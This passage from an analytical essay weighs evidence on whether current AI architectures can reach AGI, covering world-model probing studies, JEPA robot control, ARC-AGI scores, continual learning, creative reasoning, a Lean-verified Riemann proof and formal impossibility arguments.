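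In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same model and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of Manhattan's intersections, they could tell from the model's internal numbers, with at least 90% accuracy, whether the taxi was there. The model also used this information. When the researchers changed the taxi's position in those numbers to an intersection next to the destination, the model made the turn that would have been right from there.

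The errors occurred because the model lost track of where the taxi was. It stores 4,516 intersections in overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can take over. The model then picks a turn that is legal only at that other intersection. This happened mostly on long trips, far from the destination, which were very rare in training. Training trips began nine moves from the destination, while the typical test trip began 32 moves away. Strengthening the position signal removed much of the model's tendency to make illegal turns.

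The model was still unreliable, making an illegal turn on about a quarter of the trips with forced detours. But if it had lacked a map, the training method itself would have been in doubt. Having a good map but tracking position unreliably is a more ordinary engineering problem, which more varied training might fix.

The results for physics are less favourable. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets until it could predict their paths accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should have been easy for a model that had learned Newton's law of gravity. Its answers implied a nonsensical law, and a different one for different samples of solar systems. The model could predict orbits but apparently had not learned the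 law that explains them.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the set-up and found three changes that corrected it. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network started with no information that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The transformer then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted its input to the last few positions, it could no longer fit a curve to the whole orbit, and it developed internal representations of gravitational force.

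So transformers can learn Newtonian physics from data, but researchers who already knew the answer had to choose the right restrictions. A short memory works for predicting planetary motion because a planet's next position depends only on its last two, if the time steps are small. The same restriction would ruin a language model, which may need a fact from a hundred pages earlier.

Most of these experiments used small networks trained on a single kind of data, so they are limited evidence about frontier LLMs. An LLM doesn't have to discover gravity from coordinates, because people have written the law down. The more important question is whether it can work out the rules of an environment nobody has described to it. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest it often can, and even Marcus thought Astra was building explicit models of unfamiliar environments. However, those environments are simple puzzle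 games in which nothing is slippery, blurred or partly hidden.

### How JEPA works

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Like an LLM, it learns by predicting, but it predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of the exact words or pixels.

LeCun gives the example of a camera filming the corner of a room. The current frame doesn't show whether somebody is about to walk in or the light is about to change, so a video generator has to invent such details. A developer who trains it to get every pixel right is partly training it to guess things it can't predict. LeCun argued in Paris in July that generative models are therefore the wrong tool for real-world data (French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*).

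The best-documented version comes from LeCun's former team at Meta, in Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*. One network, the encoder, turns video into lists of numbers called a representation. A second network, the predictor, sees a video with some patches hidden and tries to predict the representation of the missing parts. In simplified form, training reduces

‖P(E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

where x is the visible part of the video, y is the complete video, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Ē is a copy of the encoder that changes more slowly. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The encoder can reduce this error by leaving out things that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. It could also cheat by giving every video the same representation, which would make prediction perfect and useless. The slow-changing copy is there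 to prevent that.

To control a robot arm, Assran and colleagues trained another predictor on under 62 hours of robot video to predict how a movement would change the scene. A user supplies a photograph of the desired result. The software uses the predictor to simulate 800 possible movements, keeps those whose predicted results are closest to the photograph, and tries variations on them. After ten rounds, the arm makes the best movement, the camera takes a new image, and the process repeats. Planning each movement takes about 16 seconds.

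The encoder and predictors are transformers that run on ordinary chips. LeCun's objection is therefore to what developers train networks to predict, and JEPA's success would not show that transformers or digital hardware were a dead end.

### What JEPA has achieved

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating demonstrations.

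| Task | V-JEPA 2 (cup / box) | Octo (cup / box) |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding it | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick it up and place it | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

These are good results for a robot in an unfamiliar room, but the researchers helped it. For the pick-and-place task, they supplied photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the goal, and they tried several camera positions by hand until one worked.

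They also adapted Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, to control the same kind of arm. Cosmos never completed the pick-and-place task and needed four minutes to plan each movement. This supports LeCun's view that predicting pixels is wasteful, but it was apparently the first attempt to control a robot with Cosmos, and specialists might have done better.

But the training data for these models undermine his calculation about the four-year-old. V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as the child has been awake. Cosmos learned from 20 million hours, or 1,250 times as long, yet neither model can tidy a bedroom. More video is evidently not enough, so the child must learn more from each hour, perhaps by handling things as well as watching them. That fits LeCun's complaint that AI learns inefficiently, which is a better argument than the one about bytes.

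Planning further ahead is difficult for JEPA. Its errors grow as it predicts further into the future, much as LeCun says an LLM's errors compound when it writes a long answer. The number of possible action sequences also grows exponentially. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026), a paper from AMI Labs, addresses this by stacking several JEPAs, with the upper ones making rough long-range plans and the lower ones filling in the movements. In a simulated maze, the top level keeps track of where a four-legged robot is but ignores the position of its legs. Using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and took less computation.

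A fourth level lowered success to 63%, and a third level worsened performance on another task, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training data. The researchers tested the method on recordings of real robots but did not use it to control one. The method is a promising way to address a known weakness, but it is still at an early stage.

### Robots and cars in late 2026

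The most recent robot results come from Meta, although French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) presents them as part of AMI's programme. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter JEPA predictor on data from 12 kinds of robot. They gave it only a photograph of the final result and compared it with two models that take written instructions.

| Task | RoboJEPA | π0.5 | π0-FAST |
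|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 67% | 5% | 22% |
| Lift it | 50% | 0% | 12% |
| Pick it up and place it | 27% | 53% | 40% |

The comparison is rough because the models received different instructions and training. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5 never managed to lift an object because the word "lift" is rare in its training data, which consists mostly of pick-and-place tasks. If so, π0.5 had learned a routine more than a general understanding of objects. But RoboJEPA did worse at the most useful of the three tasks, and even the best score, 53%, would be far too low for work in a restaurant kitchen.

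Performance improved predictably with scale. Models could move an arm to a chosen position after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, but needed about 10²² to push an object towards a target. Bigger models alone may not be enough, since the researchers estimate that RoboJEPA's prediction error is already close to the minimum for its current data and training method. That minimum fell when they trained models to predict further ahead.

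Other developers are still pursuing video generation. The robotics company 1X (2026) announced in January that its humanoid robot NEO uses a video model to attempt tasks with objects it has never encountered. If this approach succeeds, LeCun will have been wrong to reject pixel prediction, though right that robots need more than text.

Self-driving cars are further along than household robots, and LeCun's evidence from them depends on a strict standard. He says nobody has built a Level 5 car, which could drive anywhere a person can. A Level 4 car also needs no human driver, but only in certain areas or conditions. Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in Level 4 cars in several US cities in 2025. LeCun replies that cars near this level rely heavily on hand-engineering, including explicit models of the road, rather than on learning from data alone. That is a fair point about how machines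 learn, but Level 4 cars could take work from taxi drivers however they are built.

LeCun's comparison with the teenager is also less lopsided than it sounds. At the rate he uses for small children, a 17-year-old has already spent at least 68,000 waking hours judging distances, dodging things and watching other people drive before taking the 20 hours of lessons. LeCun would agree that this experience counts, since he thinks it gives people a world model. The fair comparison is then 68,000 hours for the teenager against billions of hours for the machine, so the teenager still needs far less experience.

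### Does AGI need to understand the physical world?

An AI system that can't master physical tasks would not qualify as AGI under the Metaculus definition, which includes assembling a model car, but it still could under LEAP's definition, which covers only non-physical work.

Some non-physical jobs require a good sense of the physical world. An architect has to notice that a door will hit a radiator, and a mechanical engineer has to see that nobody could reach a bolt with a spanner. LEAP's definition covers these jobs, so the weakness in spatial reasoning that the International AI Safety Report noted could delay AGI even if AI surpassed every lawyer and accountant. AI can partly make up for this weakness with tools, such as a simulation that tests whether a bridge will hold, but it has to identify when such a test is needed.

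LeCun's argument would matter more if it applied to agents in general. An agent that manages a company's suppliers also has to predict the consequences of its actions, such as whether a late payment will lose the company a contract. If LLMs can't make such predictions, they will fail at office work too. Their success at software tasks that take a person a week suggests that they can predict consequences, at least where they can test each step and undo mistakes. It is harder to test how much delay a supplier will tolerate, and an agent can't simply undo the damage if the supplier loses patience.

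Most forecasts of AGI by 2030 depend on AI automating AI research, not on LLMs understanding the physical world. That research consists largely of programming and mathematics, which LeCun agrees LLMs do well. Research on robots is partly suited to this kind of automation. Zholus and colleagues found that a model's prediction error on recorded data was a good guide to how well it would plan, so an AI researcher could test many ideas without using a robot. New recordings are slower to get, because faster software can't make a robot arm pour a glass of water any sooner. The 23 datasets behind RoboJEPA contain only 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions.

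In October 2025, LeCun predicted that LLMs would be obsolete within five years (The Financial News (2025)). Even if he is right, AGI could still be near, because LLMs might help design the world model that replaces them.

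## Can current models learn new skills and have new ideas?

Current models can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical person needs, and one has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. Their parameters don't change as they work, so they keep what they learn on a job only in notes. It is less clear whether a model can produce a new scientific theory or tell which questions are worth asking.

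### Do models only recombine what they have seen?

Chollet and Marcus have long argued that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training data and badly on new ones. On this view, a chatbot that passes a law exam is mostly drawing on the thousands of similar questions it has read. Chollet designed the ARC tests to remove that advantage.

In each ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, every first grid might contain several blue shapes, and every second grid only the largest of them, now red. The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid and draw the result exactly. Tasks in ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, often combine several rules.

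ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and a set of legal actions, but gets no rules and no stated goal, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The player can find out what the squares represent and how to win only by acting and watching what happens. To score 100%, an AI must finish every level in no more actions than people typically needed on their first attempt.

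In 2024, GPT-4o scored about 5% on ARC-AGI-1. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, which cost thousands of dollars a task. At the time, Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never seen. On ARC-AGI-2, the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% for $0.20 a task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner a year later scored 91.25%.

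The large commercial models have done better still. The table combines figures from Faisal and ARC Prize's *Results*. It has two columns for ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize tests models both with its standard harness and with one that uses the developer's memory features.

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, developer's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
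| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

These results were expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a cost of $26,098 for the run that scored 62.7% and $18,817 for the one that scored 99.9%. The foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, so the cheaper run cost as much as about 1,470 human attempts. Making Astra think less didn't save money. On its "low" setting with the standard harness, it scored 17.5% and cost $38,166, perhaps because it wasted so many moves.

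The foundation had expected people to keep one advantage, because it thought even an AI that could finish the games might need far more exploration than a person. But with OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Astra had to discover the games' rules while playing, so the result is strong evidence against the claim that models fail whenever a problem is new.

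A sceptic can still question how new the problems were. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* attributes the rise in scores to optimization for the test, and some of the 2026 results support this. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. If the grid puzzles in the first two tests measured a general ability to handle novelty, one would expect more of that ability to carry over to the games in the third. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, also reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. It is far too small to have much general knowledge, so systems can evidently learn to solve these puzzles as a specialized skill.

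Chollet has narrowed his claim, and his doubts now concern invention more than adaptation. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*, a report he co-wrote, still described AI reasoning as limited by how much relevant knowledge a model has. The foundation's September article on Astra, which he reviewed, calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change". The article denies that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The foundation had warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so this is not simply an excuse after the fact. ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will test what the organizers call the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones.

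Marcus had already accepted Astra as a genuine advance and credited its use of symbolic models. The replays support his view that symbols are valuable. Astra recorded its position in one game as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" and wrote its plans as ordered lists of operations. But it devised this notation itself during play, which is evidence against the idea that a language model needs engineers to supply one.

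### Apple's puzzles

The best-known evidence that models could not really reason came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that they could make steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest solution takes

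2ⁿ − 1 moves

so three discs take 7 moves, eight take 255 and fifteen take 32,767. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As they approached that size, they began to write less reasoning instead of more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle hardly helped. Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating to LLMs" in BLOG@CACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*.

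Alex Lawsen replied to Apple within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed the model Claude Opus as its first author. He pointed out that some of the failures came from limits on output length. At ten tokens a move, the solution to the fifteen-disc Tower of Hanoi takes over 300,000 tokens, but the models could write at most 64,000. Apple had also counted failures on puzzles that had no solution. One puzzle asks how to get several pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left with whom, and six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the Hanoi moves, they could write it.

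The reply does not explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly ever solved the eight-disc puzzle, whose 255 moves need only about 2,500 tokens, so it was making real mistakes in a long, repetitive procedure. However, Marcus admitted that many people also fail at eight discs, and nobody concludes that they can't reason.

For practical work, it matters more whether a model can recognize that a problem calls for a program and then write one. When the ARC Prize Foundation let Astra run code, it wrote a route-finder for a maze game, then added modules for combat and moving patrols as it met them. METR found that the best agents complete week-long software tasks, which also counts against a general collapse at some fixed level of complexity. But *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the research, found that models still fail in some seemingly simple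 situations. Marcus now puts more weight on open-ended tasks whose answers are hard to check than on puzzles.

### Do models stop learning once they are trained?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, said on Patel's podcast in September 2025 that LLMs were a dead end. In his view, they learn to imitate what people write, whereas animals keep learning from the consequences of their actions. He expected a new kind of system that would learn continually, with no separate training phase.

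The complaint about imitation applies less to models trained extensively with reinforcement learning, because they learn from whether their own attempts succeed. But that learning ends when the company releases the model, so Sutton's point about continual learning still applies.

Patel had made a more practical version of the argument that June, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). Human employees are useful largely because they get better at the job over months. Patel compared working with an LLM to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No one would learn to play that way. He thought there was a 50% chance that by 2032 AI could learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work.

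**New training can erase old skills.** Developers could let a model keep adjusting its parameters after release, but different skills share the same parameters, so learning one can damage another. Take a network with only two parameters, a and b, that calculates ax + by. With a = 1 and b = 1, it correctly answers 2 when x and y are both 1. Its developer then trains it to answer 3 when x is 1 and y is 0. Training raises a to 3 and leaves b at 1, since b has no effect when y is 0. The network now answers the new question correctly, but it answers 4 instead of 2 to the old one.

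Setting a to 3 and b to −1 would have satisfied both. Training missed this solution because it used only the new example. In a large network, a small training step of size η changes the error on an old task by about

−η (g_old · g_new)

where each g is the gradient, a list of how much the error on that task rises as each parameter increases. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their product is negative and the old error goes up. Researchers call the result catastrophic forgetting.

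A developer can prevent much of this forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, but this is slow and requires keeping the old data. Another approach is to change as few parameters as possible. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught a model new facts and then retested it on older questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training, but by 11% when they updated only the small set of memory entries most relevant to the new facts.

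Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tried a different method in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026). They showed a model an example of the skill it was to learn, then used its answers to train a copy that had not seen the example. These answers are close to what the model would have written anyway, so training on them disturbs less of what it already knows. One model learned several skills in a row this way without getting worse at the earlier ones. This is real progress on forgetting, but the method still needs examples, and an accountant learns hundreds of small lessons a year, mostly from vague feedback that nobody has turned into training examples.

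The most successful systems of 2026 avoided the problem by keeping notes instead of learning. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first, once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history into a summary. Its parameters had not changed, so the games had been testing the memory around the model as well as the model itself.

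In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) shows that a much smaller system can do well by taking notes. His agent uses an open model and runs on a single graphics card. It tries a few actions at a time, then records in files the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and the scripts it can reuse. It scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard without training any parameters on the test games. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program and test the program's predictions against what happened. They report scores of 95–99% on the public games.

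An agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces 1.44 million in an eight-hour day, more than a million-token context window can hold. If it relies on notes instead of learning, it has to summarize or search its records before the first day is over, and each summary leaves something out. METR's results suggest that agents can cope with this for about a week of software work, where much of the important information is in the code itself. The results provide little evidence about jobs in which someone slowly gets to know a hundred clients.

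Notes also suit some kinds of knowledge better than others. A note can easily record that a client wants invoices by the 25th, but it is hard to write down an editor's sense of when a paragraph is too long, and harder still to write down a saxophone player's breath control. Models often have such skills already from training, which may be why notes work as well as they do. Notes are less useful when a skill is both hard to describe and missing from the training data.

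A major reason Patel shortened his forecast in November 2026 was progress in mathematics, not a solution to continual learning. Sutton's description of how LLMs work still fits the systems that did best on ARC-AGI-3, since their parameters stayed fixed as they played. His conclusion that LLMs are a dead end is weaker, because a fixed model with good notes can do much more than he allowed. He could be right about how these systems learn even if they go on to do most office jobs.

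### Can a model make a creative leap?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). Induction finds a general rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from given rules, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy thinks LLMs have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for the abductive "jump" to new basic principles.

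His example is Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1907, Newton's theory fitted almost every observation. Experiments had confirmed to one part in a billion that a body's resistance to being pushed is proportional to its weight, which is why heavy and light objects fall at the same speed. The only known exception was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. An AI that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce. It might have added a planet, but it would have had no reason to develop a new theory of space and time.

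Einstein instead imagined what acceleration feels like and realized that it is indistinguishable from gravity. Zahavy concludes that machines similarly need a physically realistic world model in which to run thought experiments. His position is close to LeCun's, although his argument is about scientific theories rather than household robots.

He concedes that an LLM given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the final equations. He thinks it might also have caught the mistake that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann for two years, when they rejected nearly correct equations because they wrongly thought the equations contradicted Newton's theory in ordinary conditions.

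The argument depends on what counts as a jump. Current models often perform abduction in the everyday sense of inventing a cause for a surprising result. For example, an agent that finds a wrong total in a spreadsheet may guess that a column contains text. Zahavy must mean something rarer, inventing a principle that nobody had stated. Most scientists never do that either, so a system could match them and still fail his test.

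Zahavy's account also contains an answer to his point about missing errors. A contradiction between theories motivated Einstein. Newton's gravity acted instantly at a distance, while electromagnetism worked through fields. Zahavy accepts that an AI could find such a conflict, much as it finds a bug in code, but doubts that it could choose the right principles to resolve it. Searching for contradictions would at least give an AI a place to start, but experiments would have to show whether it could resolve them.

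Other critics deny that a thinker needs a simulated body. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, give the example of Max Planck, who in 1900 explained the light given off by hot objects by proposing that energy comes in packets of size E = hν. No imagined sensation led him to this idea. They think LLMs instead lack a physical mechanism that penalizes errors heavily enough to force a change of mind. This argument is less convincing for a system that tests its guesses, such as Astra, which lost moves whenever it misunderstood a game and revised its rules accordingly.

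*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) breaks the jump into four steps and tests the first two: whether a model can drop its usual answer when the stated conditions exclude it, and whether it can then find a correct one. Several models could do both. In Einstein's case, this would be like telling a model that there is no planet Vulcan and asking what else could explain Mercury's orbit. The experiment doesn't test the hardest part, coming up with the conditions.

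There is also some evidence from laboratory science. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that Google's Co-Scientist system has generated hypotheses and that experiments later confirmed some of their predictions. These hypotheses show that a model can propose an explanation worth testing, but they fall well short of a new foundation for physics, and researchers chose which predictions to test. Zahavy had not changed his claim by July, when he presented the paper at a leading machine learning conference.

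### What the Riemann proof shows about originality

The strongest new evidence comes from mathematics, which Zahavy had explicitly included in his argument. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) quotes him as writing that "the necessity of the Abductive Jump remains universal", with formal systems taking the place of the physical world.

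On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis holds that every non-trivial zero of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, has real part 1/2. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and published no conventional paper.

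A day later, the Lean community certified that the proof was correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the checks. The statement came from Lean's standard mathematical library, where experts had already vetted it, so Alpöge could not have proved something easier by mistake. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two tools confirmed that the theorem matched the library's statement, and several independent programs then checked the whole proof.

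The Riemann proof was not the first such result. OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and before that GPT-5.6 had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing question about networks. These results are very hard to reconcile with a strong version of the recombination claim. Every step in a Lean proof follows from existing rules, so in a sense the Riemann proof is only recombination, but in that sense so is every human proof. Recombining known mathematics is not much of a limit if it can settle a question that mathematicians had failed to answer for more than 150 years.

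Zahavy has an easier defence, because he expected LLMs to master deduction. The proof adds no new axioms to mathematics, so he can count all of it as deduction and keep his claim intact, but this gives "deduction" a very wide meaning. Mathematicians seldom invent axioms, but they do invent definitions, and a good definition can create a new field without changing the axioms. If Claude's proof contains a definition of that kind, it would be close to what most mathematicians mean by a new idea.

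Nobody can yet say whether the Riemann proof contains new ideas. It would fill more than 250,000 printed pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), and no one had understood it two days after its release, according to *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (KIberblick, 2026). The Lean community expects mathematicians to find and explain new ideas in it. They may find a few deep concepts, or an enormous number of ordinary steps that no person would have had the patience to take. Alpöge is also an expert in the field, and his judgement may have influenced which approaches Claude pursued.

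Automatic checking helps explain why mathematics fell so quickly. If each independent attempt at a proof has a small chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a model that makes 50,000 attempts has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. A program that can check each attempt quickly and reliably can discard the failures. Without such a program, someone would have to read 50,000 plausible arguments to find the handful that work. In a real search, the model also learns from failed attempts and builds on partial results, but it still depends on a quick, reliable check. No program can provide one for history or business strategy.

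### Who chooses the question?

No program could have checked whether the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving. Riemann posed it in 1859, and generations of mathematicians established its importance by discovering how much else depended on it. By the time Claude worked on it, the problem had an exact statement and a million-dollar prize, and everyone agreed that it mattered. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team similarly thinks frontier AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalized them.

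The evidence on choosing research questions is mixed. Opus 5 did well at picking research directions in P-Zero Research's tests, where answers could be checked, but METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed. Both findings are consistent with models having good judgement where they have had many chances to learn what succeeds, and poor judgement where success is slow to appear or a matter of opinion.

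A more direct test of Zahavy's claim would be to train a model only on texts from before 1907 and see whether it arrived at Einstein's principle. Success would be strong evidence against the claim. However, far less text survives from that period than developers now use, so a failure might only show that the model had too little training data.

Patel argued that an AI researcher does not need to be an Einstein to speed up AI research, because progress in that field is easy to measure. A new network design may be as strange as Planck's idea, but it can be tested and scored. A system that tried thousands of odd designs and kept the best could in principle have found the transformer. A model that cannot make Zahavy's jump could therefore still make discoveries in this field that would have required such a jump from a person, provided it has enough chips to test its guesses.

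## Do mathematical proofs rule out AGI on current architectures?

None of the best-known proofs rules out AGI on current architectures. Some are sound but apply to a weaker system than the ones now in use, such as a transformer that must answer without writing out any reasoning. Others depend on a premise that nobody has shown to be true of human behaviour, or on one that would also make human intelligence impossible.

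A proof of impossibility would be stronger than any forecast, because no amount of money or computing power could overcome it. But it applies to real AI only if real AI meets all its premises, and most of these arguments go wrong in assuming that it does, rather than in the mathematics.

### Do small errors make long answers impossible?

An LLM builds each token on the ones it has already written. Yann LeCun argues that this dooms long answers, an argument that Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces to a 2022 paper of his. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

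(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of making no errors falls below one half after about 70 tokens and to about 0.004% after 1,000. Training that halves the error rate only doubles the length a model can reach with the same chance of success.

The algebra is correct, but Miranda points out that it needs three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent of each other, and the model never repairs one. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

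Allowing for repairs changes the result completely. Suppose a model goes off course at 1% of steps but then has a 10% chance, at each later step, of noticing the mistake and correcting it. If r is the chance of a correction, the share of the time that the model is on course settles at

r / (e + r) = 0.10 / 0.11 = 91%

and stays there however long the answer gets.

A separate checker also helps. If it catches nine in ten errors and makes the model try again, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of getting 1,000 steps right rises from 0.004% to about 36%. With a perfect checker, a longer proof is no more likely to contain an error. Claude's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has 17 million lines, succeeded because Lean rejects faulty steps. At one uncorrected error per million lines, Claude would have had about a 1 in 24 million chance of getting every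 line right.

*Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* denies that writing one token at a time causes the problem. Books seldom contain an LLM's mistake followed by its correction, so a model that only imitates books has little chance to learn how to recover. Reinforcement learning now gives models some practice at recovering, because a model can earn a high score by fixing its mistakes. METR found that agents complete week-long software tasks, which they could hardly do if every mistake were permanent.

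LeCun's formula is still a reasonable guide for tasks where mistakes go unnoticed until it is too late. For example, an agent that misreads a client's wishes on the first day may build on the error for a week. Such errors are a reason to expect uneven reliability, but they don't make AGI impossible.

### What can a transformer work out in one pass?

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of successive operations before each token, however hard the question is. If its numbers also have limited precision, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers, built from gates that count votes among their inputs, where the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results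 for transformers without written reasoning put them in this class.

TC⁰ includes multiplying and sorting numbers, but it probably excludes some tasks in which each step depends on the one before, such as working out the final order of five cups after a long list of swaps. That exclusion depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than a neighbouring class, NC¹.

The limit also matters little for short lists. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 swaps (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and large models have dozens of layers. The theorem implies that a network with any fixed number of layers will fail on a long enough list, but it doesn't establish how long that list has to be.

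Written reasoning removes the limit. The model can write down the order of the cups after each swap and work out the next order from the last one it wrote. It runs through all its layers again for each new token, using what it has already written, so a longer answer allows a longer chain of operations. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) calculated how much this extends what a transformer can compute. The table combines their results with others from the overview, for an input of length n.

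| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | Everything a computer can do in linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
| A fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can solve |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. It is the usual mathematical definition of what computers can do efficiently.

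These results show what a model could do with suitable parameters, but they don't guarantee that training will find them. They also use simplified versions of attention, and a model may need too many written steps for the answer to be practical. Still, the TC⁰ theorem doesn't cover the 2026 models that reason at length, because it applies only to a model that answers more or less at once.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

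A more ambitious proof concerns training. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have formally proved that creating human-like AI by machine learning is intractable, meaning that it is possible in principle but not in any realistic time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future. The data consist of situations paired with what people did in them. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance:

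Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

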